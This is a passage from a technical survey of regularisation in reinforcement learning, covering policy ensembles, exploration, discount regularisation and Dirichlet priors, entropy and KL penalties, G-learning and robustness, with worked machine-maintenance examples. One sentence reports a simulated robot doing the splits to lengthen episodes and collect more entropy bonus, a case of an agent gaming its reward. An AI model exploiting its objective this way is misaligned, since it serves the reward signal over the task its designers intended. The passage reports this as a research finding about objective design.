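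Suppose two policies choose between left and right. If both choose left with probability 0.9, so does the combined policy. If one chooses left with probability 0.9 and the other chooses right with probability 0.9, the combined policy chooses each half the time. Training also penalises each policy for its KL divergence from the combined policy. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the penalty keeps the four policies similar enough for one policy to imitate them all.

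After training on 200 levels per game, LEEP scored higher than PPO, which already had an entropy bonus, on new levels of the Procgen games Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish, the fourth game tested, LEEP matched PPO and varied less between runs. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided this decline.

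An ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, and averaging the four policies worked less well than taking the highest probabilities. The penalty and the way of combining policies therefore both contributed. The evidence is limited to four games, which the researchers chose because earlier work had found large gaps there. Four policies also only crudely approximate all possible environments, and the combined policy has no memory, so it cannot work by elimination. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that larger ensembles generalised better in a robot-arm task. Its policies learned by imitating an already trained agent, so the result supports ensembles in general more than LEEP in particular.

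### Exploring more during training

The other explanation for the benefit of randomness is that it widens the agent's experience. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) demonstrated this on a five-by-five grid in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent always started in one corner during training and in another during testing, with the same goal. The agents stored their Q-values in a table, so no failure could be due to a neural network. An agent that occasionally acted at random learned the training route but often failed from the new corner, while one that preferred actions it had seldom tried learned both routes reliably.

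Jiang and colleagues developed a method called EDE for Procgen. It trains an ensemble of critics and adds a bonus to the value of actions on which the critics disagree, the reverse of a lower confidence bound. Each critic predicts a distribution of returns instead of a single value, which helps separate epistemic uncertainty from ordinary randomness. Parallel copies of the agent use bonuses of different sizes, so some continue exploring after others settle on a policy. On new levels, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, an earlier value-based method. Two comparison methods that explored according to total uncertainty did worse than a plain deep Q-learning agent.

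These results do not show how much of the gain comes from learning things that matter only on new levels. As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, better exploration also improves training scores, which tends to raise test scores. In the grid, moreover, the agent could have visited the test corner during training.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, studied the harder case in which the agent could never have reached the test situations during training. In one example, every training level has its own background colour and starting position. Along the best routes, the colour predicts the right move, so the agent learns to rely on colour and fails when it sees a new one. When the agent visits more positions in each level, colour no longer predicts the right move.

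Exploration can also make value estimates less accurate. An exploring agent often visits states without taking the actions its policy would choose there. The targets for those states then depend on poorly known values, which is the same bootstrapping problem. In a navigation task with 200 training layouts, adding random transitions to the data slightly improved generalisation but increased the error of the value estimates.

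As a remedy, Weltevrede and colleagues propose Explore-Go, in which the agent explores for a random number of steps at the start of each training episode, discards that experience, and then trains from the state it has reached. Explore-Go generalised better than continuous exploration with bonuses of different sizes, the component they took from EDE, even though continuous exploration covered more states and actions. They caution that this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of value accuracy. Most of their tasks also involve reaching a particular state.

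There is similar evidence for agents that learn by imitation. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) used demonstrations of the Procgen games Maze and Heist by experts who could not see all the task information and so had to explore. With 200 training levels, agents that imitated these experts kept improving on new levels, while those that imitated fully informed experts overfitted and became slightly worse.

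### What only broader data can supply

Ghosh and colleagues describe a zookeeping robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, the robot can learn every map perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map and enter the wrong enclosure.

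Regularisation that takes this uncertainty into account can make the robot look through the windows when it is likely to misread the map. This reduces the harm from misreading, but the robot still cannot read new maps and will find the otters only 95% of the time. To do better, it needs to train in more zoos. More exploration in the old zoos might teach it that looking through windows works, but would not show it any new maps.

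In CoinRun, regularisation and a better network each improved the test score when there were 500 training levels. With 100 levels, the better network made no difference, but increasing the number of levels to 4,000 raised its score from 67% to 96%. This was a favourable case, because the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels. If an agent will face situations that its training distribution does not contain, more samples from that distribution may not help, and its designers would have to broaden the distribution.

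## Shortening the planning horizon or assuming uniform transitions

Discount regularisation and a uniform prior on next states are two of the simplest regularisers for limited data within a single environment. Discount regularisation plans with a lower discount factor than the one used to judge the policy, so distant consequences count for less. The two methods can produce exactly the same policy when every state-action pair has the same number of records, even though discount regularisation seems to change the agent's goal and the uniform prior its model.

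### Planning with a lower discount factor

Let γ be the discount factor that defines the task and γp the lower one that the agent plans with. Planning with the lower factor can lead the agent to choose a worse policy. In the machine example, where γ is 0.9, an agent with γp below about 0.62 will keep running a worn machine even if it knows the true transition probabilities, because it gives too little weight to the later benefit of a repair.

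Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain why planning with a lower discount factor, γp, can still help when the agent estimates its model from data. Holding the rewards fixed, they count the policies that would be best under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γp = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so exactly one policy qualifies unless there are ties. Raising γp never removes a policy from the set. To prove this, they take a policy that is best at a low discount factor and slow the process down by giving every state the same extra chance of staying unchanged. At a suitably higher discount factor, this multiplies every policy's value by the same constant, so the same policy is still best.

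If some states offer a lower immediate reward than others, the set contains at least A^(S−2) policies when γp is close enough to 1, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Jiang and colleagues call this "almost all" of the A^S possible policies, but with ten states and two actions this bound guarantees only 256 of 1,024.

A planner that searches fewer policies has fewer chances to find one that looks good by accident. The resulting bound concerns the loss, which is the largest difference, over all starting states, between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy found. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, that the agent knows them, and that it has n records of every state-action pair. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

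loss ≤ Rmax · [1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γp)] + [2Rmax/(1 − γp)²] · √(ln(2SA|Π|/δ) / (2n))

where |Π| is the number of policies that can be best at γp.

The first term bounds the loss from planning over a shorter horizon. It equals the largest reward times the difference between the two effective horizons, because lowering the discount factor cannot reduce any policy's value by more than that. The second term bounds the loss from planning in an estimated model. The value of the next state can be as large as Rmax/(1 − γp), so errors in the transition probabilities matter more when the horizon is long, and bootstrapping can multiply their effect by another 1/(1 − γp). More data reduce this term, and a larger set of policies increases it.

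Let h = 1/(1 − γp) be the planning horizon, let L be the logarithm in the bound, and set Rmax to 1. If |Π| stays fixed at its maximum, the bound is a constant plus −h + 2h²√(L/(2n)), which is smallest at h = √(n/(8L)). The best horizon therefore doubles when the number of records quadruples, until it reaches the true horizon.

The bound is too loose for its numerical values to be useful. With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, this formula gives a horizon of ten steps only with about 10,900 records per state-action pair. The bound then guarantees a loss of at most 95, although no policy could lose more than 100.

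The experiments show the same trade-off with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated random problems with ten states, two actions and γ = 0.99, and estimated each model from 2, 5, 10 or 20 records per state-action pair. As γp rose, the chosen policy always looked better in the estimated model. Its performance in the true environment rose and then fell, peaking at a higher γp when there were more records. A second version of the bound also covers unknown rewards. It replaces the number of policies with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can match random noise. Jiang and colleagues could show only by simulation that this complexity rises with γp.

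Prior knowledge can replace some data. In the *POMRL* (2022) experiments, giving more weight to a correct prior on the transitions lowered the loss and raised the best discount factor, as did having more data.

### Adding imaginary transitions

A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. It is a common prior for transition probabilities because updating it requires only addition. A uniform Dirichlet prior amounts to adding the same number of imaginary records, called pseudo-counts, for every possible next state. If there are N states, n real records of a state-action pair and m imaginary ones in total, the estimated chance of moving to s′ is

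(count of s′ + m/N) / (n + m) = (1 − ε) · (count of s′)/n + ε · 1/N, with ε = m/(n + m)

So the estimate is a weighted average of the observed frequency and the uniform distribution, where ε is the weight of the prior. In the coin example, adding two imaginary tosses to three real ones gave an ε of 0.4.

The same remedy works on the machine's log. Suppose the planner adds one imaginary transition into each of the three states for every action on a working machine, and is given the fact that a broken machine stays broken. It then has five records of running a worn machine instead of two, and 13 records of servicing one, with one breakdown in each set. In this model, servicing a worn machine is worth 5.42 and running it 5.12, so the agent finds the best policy, which certainty equivalence missed.

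A prior that is wrong for another state can undo this. The log contains no records of a broken machine, so a uniform prior for that state would give a broken machine a two-in-three chance of recovering each hour. Breakdowns would then lower the estimated value only slightly, and the agent would go back to running the worn machine.

Lowering the discount factor γp can't correct the plan. In the model estimated from counts, running a worn machine earns the highest possible reward every hour, so servicing it looks worse at any value of γp.

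### When the two methods give the same policy

*Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) proves an exact relation between the two methods. For any finite decision problem with transition probabilities P and discount factor γ, planning with P and the lower discount factor (1 − ε)γ gives the same optimal policy as planning with the mixed probabilities (1 − ε)P + εv and the original γ. Here ε is any weight between 0 and 1, and v is any distribution over next states that is the same for every state and action.

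The proof starts from the Bellman optimality equation for the mixed model:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ [(1 − ε) · P(s′ | s, a) + ε · v(s′)] · max Q(s′, a′)

Splitting the sum gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + c + (1 − ε)γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

c = εγ · Σ v(s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

Since v is the same for every state and action, c is a single number. The second equation therefore describes a problem with the original transitions, a discount factor of (1 − ε)γ, and c added to every reward. This raises every Q-value by the same amount, c/(1 − (1 − ε)γ), so the ranking of actions does not change. Removing c leaves the problem that discount regularisation solves.

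*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021) proved this for the uniform distribution. *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to any distribution that all states and actions share.

Surprisingly, the choice of v does not affect the best policy. Suppose the true machine has γ = 0.9 and that every hour, whatever the operator does, there is a one-third chance that it ends up broken. Otherwise the usual probabilities apply. Now suppose the extra breakdowns are replaced with free repairs, which also fix a machine that is already broken. In both cases the best policy is always to run the machine, as it is with only the usual probabilities and a discount factor of 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The extra event is equally likely after every action,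 so it gives no reason to prefer one action to another.

A related classical result holds without discounting. If every transition row contains the same distribution with weight β, each Bellman update multiplies the spread of the errors by at most 1 − β. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result.

The theorem is about policies, but the value estimates can still differ greatly. If rewards are at most 1, estimates at a discount factor of 0.6 cannot exceed 2.5, while estimates in the mixed model can approach 10. With non-negative rewards, a lower factor reduces the estimated value of any policy, most of all in states from which the policy will soon reach valuable ones. Someone checking an agent that plans with the lower factor for overestimation should compare its estimates with returns discounted at γp, because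 comparing them with returns discounted at γ could hide the error.

### What a lower discount factor does to uneven data

The theorem applies the same ε to every state-action pair. A Dirichlet prior with a fixed number of pseudo-counts does this only if every pair has the same number of records. When the counts differ, one can calculate which prior a given γp stands for. Discount regularisation has ε = (γ − γp)/γ, and a prior with m pseudo-counts has ε = m/(n + m). Setting these equal gives

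m = n · (γ − γp)/γp

The implied number of imaginary records is therefore proportional to the number of real ones. With γ = 0.99 and γp = 0.66, it is half the number of real records:

| Real records | Imaginary records, γp = 0.66 | ε | Imaginary records, fixed prior | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.33 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 10 | 0.83 |

Rathnam and colleagues describe this as stronger regularisation where there are more data. That is true of the pseudo-counts, but the weight ε is the same in both rows, so the prior supplies a third of the estimate in each. That is too much after 200 records, when the observed frequencies are fairly reliable, and too little after two records, when they are almost worthless. The fixed prior corrects both faults.

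### A separate weight for every state and action

A fixed prior still leaves open how many pseudo-counts to use. Rathnam and colleagues choose ε separately for each pair, so as to minimise the expected squared error of its estimated transition probabilities. Let p₁, …, p_N be the true probabilities of the N next states. An observed frequency has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the prior contributes a bias of ε(1/N − p). The total error is

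(1 − ε)² · Σ p(1 − p)/n + ε² · Σ (1/N − p)²

Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives

ε* = K/(K + n), where K = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1/N − p)²

This has the same form as m/(n + m), so K is the best number of pseudo-counts for that pair. K is large when the true transitions are nearly uniform and zero when they are deterministic.

When the operator runs a worn machine, the transition probabilities are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so K = 0.5/(1/6) = 3. With two records, ε* is 3/5 = 0.6, and with 50 it would be 0.06. When the operator runs a good machine, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so K is 0.92. With the 50 records in the log, ε* is only 0.02.

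K depends on the true probabilities, which the agent does not know. Using the observed frequencies instead fails when there are few records, which is when regularisation matters most. After a single record, one next state has an observed frequency of 1 and every other has 0, so the transition looks deterministic, K is 0, and there is no regularisation. Two identical records have the same effect, so on the machine's log this version would again value a worn machine at 10.

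Rathnam and colleagues use an alternative in their experiments with transition models. They draw many plausible sets of transition probabilities from the posterior distribution, which is the prior updated with the data, and choose the ε that minimises the error across the draws. With a prior of one pseudo-count per next state, the method sets ε for running a worn machine to 0.75 after one record and 0.54 after two identical records. If the planner is also given the fact that broken machines stay broken, applying the method to the whole log leads it to service a worn machine. Two lucky hours no longer count as proof, but someone still has to choose the prior, and with so few records that choice largely determines the answer.

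Giving each pair its own ε is also not equivalent to giving each pair its own discount factor, because the constant c in the proof would then vary between actions and could change their ranking.

### Tests with a transition model

Rathnam and colleagues compared discount regularisation, a fixed uniform prior and the pair-specific weights in four environments:

- the ten-state random problems of Jiang and colleagues, which they call the 10-state random chain;
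- River Swim, a row of six states with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right, where swimming left always works but swimming right means struggling against a current;
- GridWorld, a four-by-four grid where moves succeed with a different random probability in each state;
- a simulator of brain-tumour growth, where the agent decides every month whether to give chemotherapy.

Each test generated data, estimated the transitions, regularised them and solved the resulting model. It then measured how much worse the policy was than the best one in the true environment. Every test gave the agent the true rewards.

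When every state-action pair had the same number of records, the two global methods had identical losses, as the theorem implies. In the main comparison on the first three environments, the researchers chose starting states and actions at random, so the counts were only mildly uneven. Even so, the fixed prior had clearly lower average losses over 5,000 datasets than discount regularisation on the random chain and River Swim, and similar losses on GridWorld.

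The pair-specific weights did better than discount regularisation, and came close to the fixed prior or beat it. In the tumour simulator, the two global methods performed about equally, and both did much worse when their strength was badly set. The pair-specific weights came near the lowest loss there without tuning. This advantage is larger than it looks on the loss curves, because finding the best global setting on them requires testing policies in the true environment. Splitting the log into training and validation parts is a poor substitute when each pair has only a few records.

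River Swim also shows a drawback of assuming uniform transitions. A prior in which one action always moves the agent left and the other always moves it right gave a lower loss than either global method. This prior is wrong about the current but, unlike a uniform prior, it distinguishes the two actions.

Accurate probabilities are only an indirect goal, because a model with a lower squared error can produce a worse policy. In the same environment, an agent that overestimates its chance of swimming right still chooses the best policy, while one that underestimates it by a smaller amount may settle for the small reward.

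In a continuous version of River Swim, Rathnam and colleagues predicted the next position by averaging over similar records and gave less weight to less certain predictions. This method had a lower loss than using any single value of ε. They tested it only in one dimension, and they warn that the result depends on how well the chosen prior matches the environment.

### Without a transition model

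The equivalence also holds for model-free methods. Replacing each next-state value in the targets with a weighted average of that value and a constant, with weight ε on the constant, gives the same policy as lowering the discount factor to (1 − ε)γ. Discount regularisation thus pulls all value estimates toward one another, which can raise some of them, whereas subtracting a penalty for uncertainty only lowers them.

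Rathnam and colleagues tried to carry the pair-specific weights over to fitted Q-iteration by choosing, at each step, the ε that minimised the error in each Q-value. This did worse than the methods with a transition model, and worse even than a single global setting, partly because the calculation relied on the current Q-values, which were poor estimates. But even with the true Q-values, which no real agent would have, it still did worse than the model-based methods.

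The other cause is the aim of reducing each value's error separately. Suppose three actions have true values of 5, 4 and 3, and estimates of 8, 7.2 and 5.8. Moving the first two estimates to the average estimate, 7, reduces their errors, while moving the third toward 7 would increase its error. The adjusted estimates of 7, 7 and 5.8 are more accurate, but the agent can no longer tell which of the first two actions is better. With larger datasets the model-free version caught up, but regularisation was no longer necessary at those sizes.

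Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar relation for temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value V of a fixed policy by moving it toward the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, V′. With γ = 0.99 and γp = 0.66, each adjustment is proportional to r + 0.66V′ − V. Multiplying by 1.5 and rearranging gives

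1.5r + 0.99V′ − 1.5V = (1.5r + 0.99V′ − V) − 0.5V

The part in brackets is an ordinary adjustment at the full discount factor, with rewards multiplied by 1.5. The last part is the effect of adding a penalty of 0.25V² to the training objective. In general the penalty is V² times (γ − γp)/(2γp), so a lower planning factor penalises large value estimates more heavily. Training averages the penalty over the records, so it is weak for states with few records and absent for states with none. The same imbalance occurs with transition models.

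Amit and colleagues then examined how properties of the data affect the benefit of lower discount factors, using 1,000 random four-by-four grids for each comparison. Lower discount factors helped most when there was little data. They also helped more when the records were spread evenly over the states and when the process had a long mixing time, meaning that the agent's position took many steps to become nearly independent of its starting point. A short log from such a process covers only part of the environment, so estimates based on it vary more.

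Evenly spread data made discount regularisation more useful, but its unequal penalty cannot fully explain why. L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared parameters, showed the same pattern, even though in a table of values it penalises every state equally, however many records that state has.

Amit and colleagues trained the TD3 agent on simulated robot-control tasks for at most 200,000 steps and judged it by its undiscounted return. Discount factors of around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps, and lower factors generally worked best with fewer. L2 regularisation was better in some tasks and worse in others. They recommend tuning the discount factor separately for each environment and amount of data, which requires a way to test candidate values.

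### Planning for random actions

A third method also amounts to mixing transition probabilities. According to Rathnam and colleagues' 2021 comparison, Arumugam and colleagues (2018) proposed planning as if the agent would act at random with probability ε. The agent finds the best policy under this assumption, then follows it without the random actions. If rewards depend only on the state, this is the same as mixing each action's transition probabilities with the average over all actions in that state. The average differs from state to state, so the theorem does not show that this method is equivalent to lowering the discount factor.

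The comparison matched each method to a problem that should suit it:

| Method | What the planner assumes with probability ε | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | The next state is completely random | A grid with many connections between states |
| Lower discount factor | The process ends | A small reward at one end of a row and one ten times larger at the other |
| Planning for random actions | The agent takes a random action | A walk beside a cliff, with a penalty of 100 for falling |

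When the data came from random actions, each method did best on its own problem, though less clearly on the grid. As more of the recorded actions came from the optimal policy, the ranking on the cliff walk reversed, and regularisers no longer helped on the problem with two rewards. There, a log of good decisions already contains most of the information needed for planning, so regularisation adds bias with little benefit.

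The 2021 tests did not confirm that a Dirichlet prior does best on uneven data. Only the later experiments gave clearer evidence that it does. More accurate transition probabilities did not consistently produce better policies.

Planning for random actions helps only if the estimated model already includes the danger. Near a cliff, a planner whose model includes the edge will keep its distance in case of a random step. In the machine example, a random action cannot cause a breakdown in the model estimated from counts, so the agent would still run the worn machine.

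## Keeping the policy close to uniform

A uniform prior can apply to the agent's own actions as well as to next states. The agent then departs from choosing at random only where the expected gain is large enough. At every step, it receives

reward − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ ρ), where KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/ρ(a))

Here π is the agent's policy in the current state, ρ is a fixed reference policy, uniform in this case, and the logarithm is natural. A small β keeps the policy close to uniform, and a large β barely constrains it. Many papers use the temperature, α = 1/β, instead.

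The penalty is closely related to entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) · log π(a), which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With A actions, entropy is 0 for a policy that always takes the same action and log A for the uniform policy. If ρ is uniform, the KL divergence equals log A − H(π), so penalising it is the same as adding an entropy bonus to the reward and subtracting a constant. Using the entropy bonus is known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a name that *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses for entropy regularisation with a uniform reference policy.

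### The soft backup

With this penalty, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to ρ(a) · exp(βQ(a)). In the Bellman equation, the maximum over next actions becomes the soft backup:

(1/β) · log Σ ρ(a) · exp(βQ(a))

When β is close to 0, exp(βQ) is approximately 1 + βQ, and the expression is close to the average of the Q-values under ρ. When β is large, the term with the highest Q-value dominates the sum, so the expression approaches the maximum Q-value.

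Suppose that two actions both have a true value of 0, but the agent estimates them at +1 and −1. The hard maximum is 1. The soft versions depend on β:

| β | Chance of taking the first action | Soft backup, uniform prior | Plain entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 6.98 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

At β = 1, the policy's expected reward is 0.76 and the KL penalty is 0.33, which leaves 0.43. The soft backup therefore removes more than half of the overestimate. The entropy bonus instead adds 0.37 to the expected reward, giving 1.13, which is higher than the hard maximum. Both versions give the same action probabilities here, and their values differ by the constant (log 2)/β.

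### Episodes of different lengths

An entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty towards the uniform policy only by a constant at each step. If a task never ends, the constant adds the same total to every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. If episodes can end, the agent collects the constant only until then, so an entropy bonus rewards longer episodes. With two actions, a bonus weight of β = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, acting at random earns a bonus of 0.69 per step, or a discounted total of 6.9 if the episode never ends. An agent that could finish its task for a reward of 1 would do better by never finishing. Under the KL penalty, acting at random forever is worth 0, so the agent does better by finishing.

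*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022) describes a simulated robot that did the splits to lengthen its episodes and so collect more of the entropy bonus. In the paper's simple chain task, the bonus made the agent's value estimates keep rising during training. This can look like overestimation, so anyone who compares a critic's estimates with real returns should first remove the entropy term.

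An entropy bonus can also lead the agent to end episodes too early. With continuous actions, entropy depends on the probability density and can be negative. If actions range over an interval of length 0.5, even the uniform policy has an entropy of log 0.5 = −0.69, so every step adds a negative bonus. The KL penalty does not depend on the units of the action, but it is positive for any non-uniform policy, so a long episode of precise actions is penalised more than a short one.

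### G-learning

A fixed β keeps biasing the policy even after the agent has plenty of data. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, proposed raising β during training. Their method, G-learning, is Q-learning with the soft backup in place of the maximum. Written for rewards instead of costs, its update is

new G(s, a) = (1 − η) · old G(s, a) + η · (r + (γ/β) · log Σ ρ(a′) · exp(βG(s′, a′)))

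At β = 0, the agent learns the value of the uniform policy. As β grows, the update approaches that of Q-learning. Fox and colleagues argue that if the current estimates are unbiased, some intermediate β must give an unbiased target. The mean of the estimates is too low in expectation because it includes inferior actions, the maximum is too high, and the soft backup moves continuously from the mean to the maximum as β increases.

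For example, suppose two actions have true values of 0 and −1, with independent errors that are equally likely to be +1 or −1. The maximum of the estimates averages 0.25, the mean averages −0.5, and the soft backup averages the correct value, 0, when β is about 2.5. If the errors shrink to ±0.5, the worse action's estimate can never exceed the better action's, so the hard maximum is unbiased. The right β therefore rises as data accumulate, but calculating it requires the true values. Fox and colleagues instead set β = kt, where t is the number of updates and k is a constant.

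They tested G-learning on an eight-by-eight grid with walls, where the agent's moves sometimes ended in a random slide to a neighbouring square. In the easiest version, every step carried a penalty of 1. In the other two, the penalty was noisy, with a standard deviation of 2 or 4. They compared G-learning with Q-learning, Double Q-learning and three other methods over 250,000 updates, averaging 100 runs. On both noisy versions, G-learning had the lowest bias, the smallest absolute error and the best policy. Learning the value of the uniform policy also beat Q-learning at first, because Q-learning had to undo early updates that relied on very few samples, but Q-learning later overtook it.

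G-learning also behaved more cautiously on a cliff walk, where each step was penalised by 1, falling was penalised by 5, and the agent took a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning learned the short route along the edge and often fell. An agent near the edge has to avoid the downward move, and ruling out one of four equally likely moves gives a KL divergence of log(4/3) = 0.29 from the uniform policy. With the k used for this task, β reached only 0.25 by the end, so the KL penalty was still 1.15 per step, more than the penalty for the step itself. G-learning therefore preferred routes farther from the edge, where random moves did little harm.

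These are small problems with a table of values, and the agent could keep collecting data. Fox and colleagues chose k for each task by comparing the performance of policies learned in five preliminary runs, which someone with only a fixed dataset cannot do. Their schedule depends on the total number of updates, so a state-action pair with two records gets the same β as one with 200. They mention that β could vary between states but did not test this.

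Many later deep methods adjust the temperature automatically. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) explains that a fixed temperature can be a problem because the scale of the value estimates often changes as the policy improves. Its method raises the temperature when its measure of entropy falls below a target and lowers it otherwise. This controls how random the policy is, but the adjustment does not depend on how many records support each estimate.

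In the machine example, the penalty makes the agent choose the wrong action less often but does not correct its mistaken ranking of the actions. Suppose the planner uses the model estimated from the log and also knows that servicing a good machine leaves it good. In that model, a worn machine is as valuable as a good one, so running a worn machine looks better than servicing it by exactly 1, whatever β is. With β = 1, the agent runs it 73% of the time. The occasional servicing raises the true return when starting with a worn machine from 1.82 to 2.80, still far below the best policy's 7.63.

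### Robustness to changes in reward

Policy regularisation can also make an agent robust, meaning that it still does well when the environment differs from the one it trained in. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that a policy's entropy-regularised return equals its ordinary return under whichever reward function in a certain set is worst for that policy.

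One of their examples is a bandit whose two arms have rewards of 2 and 1. If the constant is chosen to match the KL penalty with β = 1, the adversary may replace the rewards r with any r̃ for which the average of exp(r − r̃) over the arms is at most 1. If the agent always pulls the better arm, the adversary can cut that arm's reward by log 2, to 1.31, while raising the other's. The regularised policy pulls the better arm 73% of the time. Against this policy, the adversary's best choice is to set both rewards to 1.62, so the agent's expected reward is at least 1.62.

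Within this set of rewards, the adversary can lower one arm's reward only by raising the other's, so the guarantee does not cover a small reduction in both. With a plain entropy bonus and discrete actions, the worst-case reward is r − log π(a), which is never lower than the original reward. The set also depends on the policy, and over many steps the adversary can concentrate its changes in the states the agent visits most often.

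In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) generalise the result for rewards. If the errors in a state's rewards can form any vector of length at most αr, the worst case lowers the expected reward by αr‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. With two actions, the reduction is αr for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71αr for the uniform policy. Derman and colleagues also derive the sets of reward errors that correspond to entropy and KL regularisation, and show that the two sets differ only by a shift in the rewards. For a uniform reference policy, this shift is the constant from the earlier example.

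An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves a converse. For any set of possible rewards, there is a reward function with which maximum-entropy training finds a robust policy. But that reward function is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so constructing it requires solving the robust problem first.

### Robustness to changes in dynamics

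The error about the worn machine was in the transition probabilities, so a guarantee about rewards does not cover it. Derman and colleagues show that robustness to transition errors requires a penalty that also depends on the value function. If those errors form a vector of length at most αP, the extra penalty is αPγ‖v‖‖π‖, where v is the vector of state values. Transition errors matter more when state values are larger, and a penalty on the policy alone cannot reflect this.

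On a five-by-five grid, adding this penalty gave the same values as explicit robust planning, which searches a set of models for the worst one. Evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with the search.

For ordinary entropy regularisation, Eysenbach and Levine's result about dynamics is weaker than their result about rewards, because it gives a lower bound instead of an equality. For a positive reward r and episodes of T steps, the bound requires training the agent on a "pessimistic" reward, which is (1/T) · log r plus the entropy of the next state. Calculating that entropy generally requires knowing the dynamics, although the term can be ignored if every transition is equally random. The range of changes in dynamics that the bound covers is at least as large as the policy's entropy, so the protection grows with the entropy coefficient. Eysenbach and Levine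 have not related this range to the sets that robust control normally uses, and they acknowledge that the method may not be robust to those sets. Derman and colleagues object that the analysis treats rewards and transitions separately, so it is unclear what happens when both change.

In these experiments, maximum-entropy training made policies more robust to some changes in the task. In one, a robot arm learned to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers then searched for the most harmful displacement of the hole. For small displacements, ordinary and maximum-entropy training both succeeded almost every time. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the hole. Both failed at larger displacements. In another task, the robot pushed a puck that the researchers moved partway through the episode. Only the policy trained with the largest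 entropy coefficient coped with large displacements.

### Tasks that require precision

Learning many ways to do a task helps only if many of them work. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) examines tasks where almost every action at a critical moment leads to failure. In its simplest example, the agent chooses one of two branches, then takes a second action between −1 and 1. On the good branch, a second action between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other gives −20. On the bad branch, every second action gives −1.

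The best policy takes the good branch and then acts precisely, but with a temperature of 1 and γ = 0.99, the bad branch has the higher entropy-regularised value, at −0.304 compared with −0.603 for the good one. The KL penalty gives the same ranking because both branches have the same length. The successful actions make up a tenth of the range, so restricting the policy to them incurs a penalty of log 10 = 2.30, which reduces the reward of 1 to −1.30. The bad branch gives −1 with no penalty, because the agent can act at random there.

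Soft actor-critic (SAC), the best-known maximum-entropy method for continuous actions, learned to take the bad branch. PPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned to take the good one. More data would not help SAC, because its preference comes from the objective and not from an error in the estimates. A weaker penalty would help, because the ranking of the branches reverses once β exceeds about 1.15. A schedule that keeps raising β, as in G-learning, would therefore eventually favour the good branch.

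Zhang and colleagues also prove a general result for problems with continuous actions: adding extra states after a chosen state can make the maximum-entropy policy there follow any distribution, without changing the true optimal policy. Doing this at every state can make maximum-entropy training produce the worst policy for the original problem. The proof shows that such cases can exist for a given temperature, but not how common they are.

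Their experiments suggest that traps occur in realistic control problems. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It learned to fly the quadrotor in a simplified simulation but failed with realistic dynamics. In the vehicle task, the researchers trained a second critic on the same data without the entropy term. At one moment when the vehicle was about to leave the path, SAC's critic gave a higher value to steering further away, while the second critic gave a higher value to steering back, the action PPO also favoured.

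SAC and PPO differ in many other ways, so a more direct test changes only the use of entropy. In a variant called SAC-AdaEnt, the agent compares the two critics' values for a sample of actions in each state and relies on the one without entropy if they disagree strongly. The table gives average returns and standard deviations, with higher returns being better:

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
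|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed temperature | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

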